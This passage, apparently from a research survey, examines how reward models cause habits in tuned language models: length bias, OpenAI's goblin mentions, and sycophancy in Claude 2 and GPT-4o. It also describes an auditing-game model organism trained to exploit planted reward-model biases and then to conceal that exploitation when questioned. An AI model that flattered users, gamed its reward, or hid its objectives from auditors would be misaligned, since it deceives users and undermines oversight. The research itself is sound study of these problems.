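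The easy version has two labels for each property, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. On the easy version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy among the 8-billion-parameter reward models, at 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a Llama 3.1 baseline. It was much better than the baseline on harmlessness (90.9% against 80.4%) but only slightly better on complexity (91.1% against 89.1%). On the hard version, its accuracy on correctness was just 51.5%. No reward model did well on all six properties.

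Some of the high scores may mean little. Five reward models, built on several language models, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, most likely because their probes always predicted the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to tune the same Llama model. For every property, the reward model's accuracy on the hard probes correlated above 0.8 with how often the tuned model's responses beat those of the original. This suggests that what a reward model represents matters for tuning. But the ten differed mainly in how much training data they had, and more data could improve both probe accuracy and the tuned models without one causing the other.

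A probe cannot show that a reward model uses the information the probe finds. In the three-number example above, a probe could detect compliments perfectly from the third number, even though that number has no effect on the score. Huo and colleagues go further and treat a response as relying on a property if its h lies close to the typical h for one of that property's labels, but this closeness doesn't show that the property influenced the score.

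The distance is still useful as a warning sign. Ignoring scores for responses far from every typical h while tuning a Llama model raised its win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%. Ignoring the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### Changing the score by editing the model

If a feature really affects the score, changing how the reward model handles that feature should change its preferences. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested this by editing only the weights of the reward head. For a direction C associated with, say, length, the edited weights are

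w′ = w − λ [(w·C) / (C·C)] C

With λ = 1, w′·C is zero, so moving h along C no longer changes the score. For example, if w is (3, 1) and C is (1, 1), then w·C = 4 and C·C = 2, so w′ = (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Adding the same positive amount to both numbers in h raises the score under w, but under w′ the two changes cancel. With λ = 0.5, moving h along C changes the score half as much as it does under w.

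To find C, Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with features assigned in advance to length, confidence, flattery and other properties. They used measured differences between responses, such as differences in word count, and rewrites that made a response longer or shorter. They then calculated how h tends to vary with each feature. For each new set of responses, the method selects edits to apply without using information about which responses people prefer.

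Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks in which style often conflicts with quality. With a single edit, the directions that Liu and colleagues calculated gave gains of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, while the autoencoder's own directions for the same features gave only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. A direction that helps to rebuild a feature may therefore differ from the one through which the feature affects the score. But the calculated directions are less specific. If longer responses also tend to be more detailed, an edit for length will remove some of the reward for detail too.

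Liu and colleagues also used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to tune two language models with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses.

| Language model | Reward used | Quality (1–10) | Unneeded length | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before tuning) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
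| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before tuning) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. The two rewards differ only in the weights of the head, so the original weights probably caused much of the extra length and flattery that tuning produced. However, the edits acted together, so the experiment does not isolate any single edit's effect.

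Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons with a method called CIRM. They looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with the output's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the prompt. They then fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so that it could no longer respond to the text. Most of these neurons were in the early layers.

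The results depended on the reward model. After 1.7% of the neurons were fixed in GRM, a small Gemma-based model, the share of its chosen responses that had more exclamation marks than the alternative fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, and the share that were longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. In FsfairX, only 0.085% of the neurons were fixed, and its preference for length and bold text did not fall.

In one example from Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX first scored a long, neatly formatted answer above a short, correct one. The long answer explained why leaves change colour with a made-up "autumn hormone". The edit reversed the ranking, but the false answer had led by only 0.016 points, a gap small enough to come from rounding. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM's choices to tune a Gemma model with DPO, the edit shortened the Gemma model's responses by less than 2%. A neuron can track length closely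 without being the main reason that length raises the score.

### Does the tuned model contain the same features?

A feature found in the reward model may not exist in the tuned model. The two networks have separate weights and often differ in size, as they did for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning trains the tuned model using the reward model's score, not the features behind it. If a reward model penalises web addresses, the tuned model may write fewer of them. But it might do so because it has learned to give shorter answers or mention fewer sources, without any feature that represents addresses as bad. To find out whether it has such a feature, a researcher has to look inside the tuned model and compare it with the reference model.

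In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the training feedback from a tuned model's activations. In one task, they tuned small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They added up the ratings in a text, divided by 5, and limited the result to between −10 and 10. A text with two rated words, a 3 and a 2, would earn a reward of 1. Because they knew the reward for every word, they could check a probe's predictions exactly.

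The researchers compared the model's weights before and after tuning, picked the five layers that had changed most, and trained sparse autoencoders on them. They wrote sets of three texts that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great" and the same sentence with "okay" or "awful" instead. They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to estimate how strongly the model had learned to favour "great". They then trained a probe to predict these distances from the autoencoders' outputs, and compared its predictions with the true rewards. They used similar methods on models tuned with DPO to be more helpful and harmless, or to be toxic.

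Marks and colleagues report that their probes associated positive feedback with features similar to those GPT-4 had separately judged relevant to the task. This supports the idea that tuned models carry readable traces of their feedback. But even an untuned language model represents the difference between "great" and "awful", so a probe could succeed without detecting anything that tuning added. Running the probe on the reference model as well would help to separate what tuning added from what was already there.

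Features that seem to reflect a reward can have simpler explanations. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. Some of its features separated the two groups clearly, but they mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. 99% of the high-reward solutions had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A simple classifier using only words and short phrases ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one 75% of the time on new examples. Such a classifier takes minutes to train, so it is a sensible check before concluding that a feature detects something like good reasoning.

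In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's features before, during and after training. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later versions, because separate autoencoders would number their features differently. The shared numbering let them measure how much each feature's average strength changed. The model was a small Qwen, and its reward came from a check on its answers to mathematics problems, not from a reward model.

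Only about ten features changed much. The largest change in a late layer was more than four times the largest in an early one. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula, while features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without training it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. So these features account for most of the effect of this short training run, which mainly made the model present answers in a format the checker could parse.

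A small group of features involved in arithmetic showed a different pattern. Removing them from the trained model sharply reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. A feature can therefore be necessary for a behaviour without accounting for most of the improvement from training.

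## When has a reward signal explained a tuned model's behaviour?

Developers and researchers have tried to trace several habits of tuned models to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's investigation of why its models kept mentioning goblins is the most complete public example, partly because the company could check the reward scores it had used.

### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time. It gives no absolute rates, so the words may still have been rare.

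The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is almost 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

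The concentration of goblin mentions in the Nerdy personality suggested a cause specific to that personality, since a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. That cause was not necessarily the reward. Nerdy's system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which alone could have led it to mention goblins sometimes.

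OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not mean that a response with a goblin beat one without it 76.2% of the time. OpenAI also did not publish the size of the reward gap. Without the gap and β, nobody outside the company can calculate how much more common goblins should have become.

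The responses in this comparison were not counterfactual rewrites, and those with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. The playfulness might have raised the reward while the goblins had no effect on it. That would matter to someone repairing the reward, but less to someone explaining the habit, because tuning makes whole high-scoring responses more probable. A word that often appears in them can spread even if it adds nothing to their scores.

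The Nerdy reward could not directly explain why goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit had spread, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. With invented numbers, this could mean a rise from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt and carried it over to other conversations.

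A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data suggested that a reward can also affect behaviour indirectly, through training examples. Many examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and others mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful responses, some of which contain goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's responses as fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns the habit by imitation, so the habit can persist even when it is no longer rewarded.

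After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

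Retiring a personality removes its prompt without retraining the model, so the drop in March is not evidence about the reward. The increase in GPT-5.5 fits OpenAI's explanation that the habit had spread beyond Nerdy, but a model trained without the reward would be a better test. OpenAI does not report such a test, and because the company also filtered the data, a later drop would not show how much each change contributed. It is also unclear why a reward for nerdiness came to favour goblins.

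### Longer answers

By 2023, several research teams had noticed that tuned models write longer answers than their reference models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the reward was the cause. They tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, using reward models they had trained themselves.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Chat |
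|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | People | Upvotes | Generated by a model |
| Average length before and after tuning (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after tuning on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after tuning on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
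| Win rate of the longest of eight reference responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To separate the effect of length from other effects on the reward score, researchers sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much tuning raised the average score within each group. On web questions, tuning raised the average score by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length, so almost all of the improvement came from writing longer responses.

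Few of the tuned model's answers to web questions were as short as the reference model's, so this estimate is based on a small overlap in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the tuned model's answers closer in length to the reference model's. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15% on web questions, 57% on technical questions and 19% in chat, so length still accounted for most of the gain on web questions and in chat.

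They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a response says:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a response of that length scores 1, and responses of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5. Language models then judged each tuned model against the reference model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. As the table shows, tuning on length alone did about as well as tuning on the learned reward.

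Tuning on length alone must have changed something besides length, so the results don't show that the learned reward was just a measure of length. On web questions, the model tuned on length alone averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the model tuned on the learned reward, and won almost as often. The longest of eight reference responses averaged 141 tokens but won no more often than chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the least penalised way to write more was to give more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53%, 58% and 51%.

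Changing the learned reward gives more direct evidence. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer, then trained new reward models. On technical questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Answers from a language model tuned with the new reward averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the reference model's, and beat the original tuned model's answers 57% of the time. The original tuned model probably wrote longer answers than the reference model because its reward model gave higher scores to longer answers.

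The other tasks were less informative because the repair didn't work. In chat, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and tuning still made responses longer. On web questions, the new reward model's accuracy was 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

More recent work by Liu and colleagues supports the same explanation. Their edits to a reward head, described earlier, also led to shorter answers after tuning. But some newer reward models penalise padding, so when a current chat model writes too much, we can no longer safely assume that its reward model scored longer answers higher.

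### Flattery in Claude 2

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examines whether human preferences and the reward model taught Claude 2, an early Anthropic chat model, to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers had access to Claude 2's matched reward model.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, but the effect was small, since no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

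The researchers then had the reward model score replies to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the most convincing misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts, so typical ones might have scored lower.

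So the reward model did sometimes favour flattery, but tuning on it did not always produce more. Sharma and colleagues used three measures:

- **Feedback:** whether the model praises a text more when the user likes it.
- **Answers:** whether it changes a factual answer to suit the user's belief.
- **Mimicry:** whether it repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

When researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, flattery in answers and mimicry decreased. But during reinforcement learning with the same reward model, which produced Claude 2, flattery in feedback and mimicry increased. The two settings had different starting models and prompts, and either might explain the difference in mimicry.

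Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Best-of-n sampling with these scores produced less flattery than with the ordinary scores. A reward can therefore reduce flattery compared with the starting model while still leaving more than a better reward would. Claude 2 flattered users before reinforcement learning began, so the reward cannot be the only cause.

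### Predicting when a reward increases flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the solution of the tuning objective to work out when tuning should make a model agree with false claims more often. Suppose a fraction p of the reference model's responses to a prompt agree with the user's false claim, and the rest correct it. Ideal tuning changes that fraction by

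p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that agree, m₀ is the same average over those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose every response that agrees with the claim scores 0.5 points higher than every response that corrects it, and β is 1. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the tuned model will agree about 29% of the time. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the tuned model will agree about 1.6% of the time. The same reward gap adds far fewer percentage points when the reference model rarely agrees.

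When tuning is weak, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two groups' average scores. With strong tuning, a few responses with very high scores can dominate m₁ or m₀ and reverse the prediction, which is a reason to look at the top of the score distribution as well as its average.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a correct one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-n to responses from another language model. Agreement with the user increased with n on prompts where the reward favoured it and decreased on the others.

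This is a stronger result than a correlation found afterwards, because the scores correctly predicted the direction of the change on a different model's responses. It may also explain the mixed results for Claude 2. If a reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the overall change depends on which prompts the researcher uses.

### Changing the reward to change flattery

The clearest evidence that a reward can cause flattery comes from a controlled experiment at Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model many times, using a language model as a judge to supply the reward. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote two rubrics for each with Claude's help. In one they told the judge to emphasise the value, and in the other to emphasise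 its opposite.

Flattery became part of the reward without either rubric having to mention it. The supportiveness rubric, for example, rewarded responses that "validate [the user's] views". Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted how often each trained model agreed with a claim it should have challenged.

| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when the rubric emphasised the value |
|---|---|
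| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on its opposite. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Only the rubric differed within each pair, so it must have caused the difference, apart from chance variation between runs.

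The effect is small, even though the researchers chose values that seemed likely to reward flattery. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased flattery and others reduced it. A judge's rubric can therefore make a model more flattering, but this experiment does not show how often that happens in commercial systems.

### Flattery that was there before the reward

Preference tuning may cause less flattery than people think. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how often each model flattered the user before and after preference tuning with DPO or a related method.

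| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Shares the user's opinion | Flatters when giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, supervised fine-tuning had already brought the model to at least 92% of its later score. OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference tuning, in a stage where programs checked its answers.

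Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that increased flattery when added and decreased it when subtracted. In all three models' preference data, the preferred responses lay further along this direction, on average, than the rejected ones. Even so, a prediction that flattery would rise, based only on the preference data, would have been wrong more often than right.

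These models are small, and DPO has no separate reward model, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models tuned by reinforcement learning. Other language models, already tuned on preferences by their own developers, also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, which creates a problem similar to the goblin loop. Some of the flattery could have come from a reward used on one of those earlier models. It would then already be present in the reference model, and comparing one model before and after preference tuning would not detect it.

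### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is probably the best-known case in which a company blamed its reward signals for a model's behaviour, but the public evidence is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. Two days later, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

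OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its primary reward. It thought the new thumbs-up reward had probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal the problem. Most of the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery.

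The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had access to the actual rewards. But it did not publish a comparison of how those rewards scored flattering and unflattering answers to the same prompts, or retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so it showed that the update was responsible but not which part of it.

Memory, rather than the reward, could plausibly explain some of the flattery. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the problem worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 chat models with and without a short profile of the user before the question. With the profile, every model agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 6.97 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. No training took place between the two conditions, so researchers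 should check what information the model had about the user before attributing a flattering answer to the reward.

### A model with planted biases

In all the cases so far, investigators had to infer the cause. Anthropic built a model whose behaviour had a known cause, so that teams could practise looking for hidden objectives. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version made from Llama 3.3 70B.

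The researchers instilled the habits in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they sampled several responses to each prompt, used a classifier to count how many of the biases each response exploited, and treated that count as the reward. They used DPO to train the model to favour the two highest-scoring responses over the two lowest-scoring.

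The DPO training covered 46 biases and held out another five. The researchers removed examples where their classifier found that a held-out bias applied, so that training would not directly reward them. They then tested five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each.

| Training after the documents | Trained biases | Held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on high-scoring and low-scoring responses | Exploitation increased | Exploitation increased |
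| Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring responses only | Exploitation increased | Exploitation decreased |

The reward explains the trained habits well because the researchers designed it to produce them. It does not explain the held-out habits in the same way. A researcher who looked for a reward gap between training responses with and without one of these habits would find little or nothing. The model seems to have learned a broader rule of exploiting whatever it believed reward models favoured, and it got those beliefs from the documents.

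The training method also mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a response could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. Supervised fine-tuning on those examples would teach the model not to exploit the bias. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so a pair in which neither exploits the bias would teach the model little about whether to do so. The same reward could therefore strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on the training method.

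When asked about its behaviour, the model at first explained that it was exploiting biases in reward models. After the researchers trained it to conceal this, it almost never admitted exploiting them in their automated tests, although it continued to do so.

A sparse autoencoder gave more promising results. One of its features was active where the model added a needless decimal point, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and also on documents describing these biases. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they were looking for, and are unsure whether the feature would have led a team without that knowledge to the answer.

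### What makes the explanation causal

The case that a reward signal explains a tuned model's behaviour is strongest when four conditions hold. First, the researcher scores responses with the reward used in training. Second, the comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Third, the behaviour becomes stronger while the model is trained on that reward. Fourth, retraining with only the reward changed makes the behaviour weaker or stronger.

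| Case | Actual reward | Same-prompt comparison | Growth during training | Effect of changing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Length | Yes | Yes | Measured before and after | Shorter answers on one task |
| Flattery in Claude 2 | Yes | Yes | For some kinds | Less flattery with best-of-n |
| Flattery in Meta's experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 5.98 points |
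| Flattery in GPT-4o | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not isolated |
| Planted biases | Yes | Yes | Measured after each stage | Not tested |

Changing the reward is the most convincing test because the other three can be misleading. A habit might become more common during training because it accompanies something else the model is learning, and a reward might favour a habit that was already as common as it would ever be.

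A preference that accounts for very little of the variation in a judge's scores can still cause a particular habit in a model trained on them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a judge's hidden preference can pass to a model trained on the judge's scores. In two settings, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different preferences. This part was a few per cent of the variation in the reward, but without it the hidden preference no longer passed to the trained model. The remaining reward still changed the model and taught it the required format.

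Even an experiment that changes the training can give misleading results if its set-up is unrealistic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that tuning taught models to get higher rewards without giving more correct answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* describes an attempt to repeat one of its experiments. The researchers reproduced the effect with roughly the original set-up. When they made the set-up more realistic, the effect disappeared and training raised accuracy to more than 70%.

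## Can a reward model explain a model it did not train?

Outsiders usually have a tuned model and a public reward model that played no part in training it. They use the public reward model as a substitute because they don't know which rewards the developers used. Suppose a chat model often opens with a compliment, and a public reward model scores answers 1 point higher when they open with one. This is not enough to conclude that the developers' own reward favoured compliments and that tuning therefore made them more common.

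This conclusion depends on three claims:

1. The public reward model responds to the compliment itself, not to something that comes with it.
2. The hidden reward favoured compliments too.
3. The hidden reward's preference was strong enough to change how often the chat model writes them.

Counterfactual rewrites can test the first claim. The last claim depends on β, the spread of the scores and how often the reference model already wrote compliments. Most of the uncertainty is in the claim about the hidden reward, which outsiders can't test directly.

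### How similar are two good reward models?

Two reward models can have different preferences even though both learned to predict which answers are better, which is the usual reason given for expecting their preferences to be similar. If each picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, they must agree on at least 60% of pairs, but they could be wrong about entirely different ones. Outsiders mostly want to explain faults, and many faults come from pairs that the hidden reward model got wrong. The public reward model's accuracy does not show whether it gets the same pairs wrong.

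Correlations have the same problem. If two sets of scores have correlations of a and b with human ratings, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.7, this range runs from −0.02 to 1, so two reward models that both track human ratings fairly well could be almost unrelated to each other. In practice they are more alike, though two public reward models in Christian and Kirk's comparison still ordered about a fifth of random pairs of items differently.

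### A preference for familiar text

Part of the disagreement comes from the language models that developers build reward models on. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models, then scored the answers with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Because each reward model has its own scale, they ranked the scores for each prompt and averaged the ranks.

The reward models in each family ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. Every reward model ranked the same answers, so any differences in quality between the eight language models' answers can't explain this result. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference pairs, which include some of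 Tulu's own answers, favoured Tulu more than those trained on Skywork's pairs did.

So a Llama-based reward model gives a Llama-based chat model a small advantage over a Qwen-based one. This bias should be smaller when a researcher compares a tuned model with its own reference model, because both belong to the same family.

Language models that act as judges differ in whether they favour their own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own outputs, 9 disfavoured them and 3 showed no measurable bias either way. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the strongest preferences for its own text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge gave their own families win rates 3.8% and 2.6%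 higher than other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave its family a win rate 2.8% lower. There is no standard correction for this bias, so a researcher has to measure it for the particular judge.

### Why the best benchmark score is a poor guide

An outsider choosing among dozens of public reward models will probably take the one with the best benchmark score. Malik and colleagues tested how well that score predicts the quality of the answers a reward model selects. They had a fine-tuned but not yet preference-tuned Tulu model write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest. The quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

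They then used 17 reward models to tune the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning. Before this tuning, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two columns of results come from different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu's pairs (some also on Skywork's) | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
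| Built on Tulu, deliberately trained badly | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the best benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but tuning with them barely improved the Tulu model. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both built from the same Llama base model, so sharing a base model was not enough to make the tuning work well. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

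If developers follow this advice, their hidden reward models will come from their own language models, and the top public reward model may be a poor match. The results also show that a tuned model's general ability reveals little about the reward used to tune it. The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark but led to nearly the same result. However, the tests mostly measured skills such as mathematics and coding, so they don't show whether a shared lineage matters as much for habits such as flattery. All 17 reward models also split text into tokens the same way as Tulu, so the experiment did not cover reward models from unrelated families.

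Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. But reinforcement learning, as described earlier, also depends on how widely the scores are spread.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on whose answers it judges. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on answers from an existing dataset. It picked the better answer in 76% of pairs from that dataset, but in only 59% of pairs written by the language model they were about to tune. Another, trained only on that language model's answers, was 63% accurate on the dataset and 66% accurate on the language model's own pairs. An outsider should therefore test a public reward model on labelled pairs of answers from the tuned model and its reference model before relying on it.

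### When more accurate reward models give worse results

Some experiments have found that the most accurate reward model isn't the best one to train with. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tuned three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved each at many points in its training, so the relevance models, for example, ranged in accuracy from 49% to 69%. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best tuned models. For relevance, the most useful reward model gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one, which fits Razin and colleagues' explanation.

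This evidence has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues judged the tuned models with three other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate. They also used a single dataset and picked the best of many training runs, so chance may have helped some of the moderately accurate reward models.

Later work supports the more limited conclusion that accuracy on a general benchmark poorly predicts the results of training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the language model. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted this improvement much better. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts correlated with the results of tuning at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter measure that also took their reasons into account had a correlation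 of 0.95 on one benchmark.

### Traces of the training data

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the way somebody collected its data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same kind of reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

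memorisation = average P(human choice) when the pair was in training − average P(human choice) when it was absent

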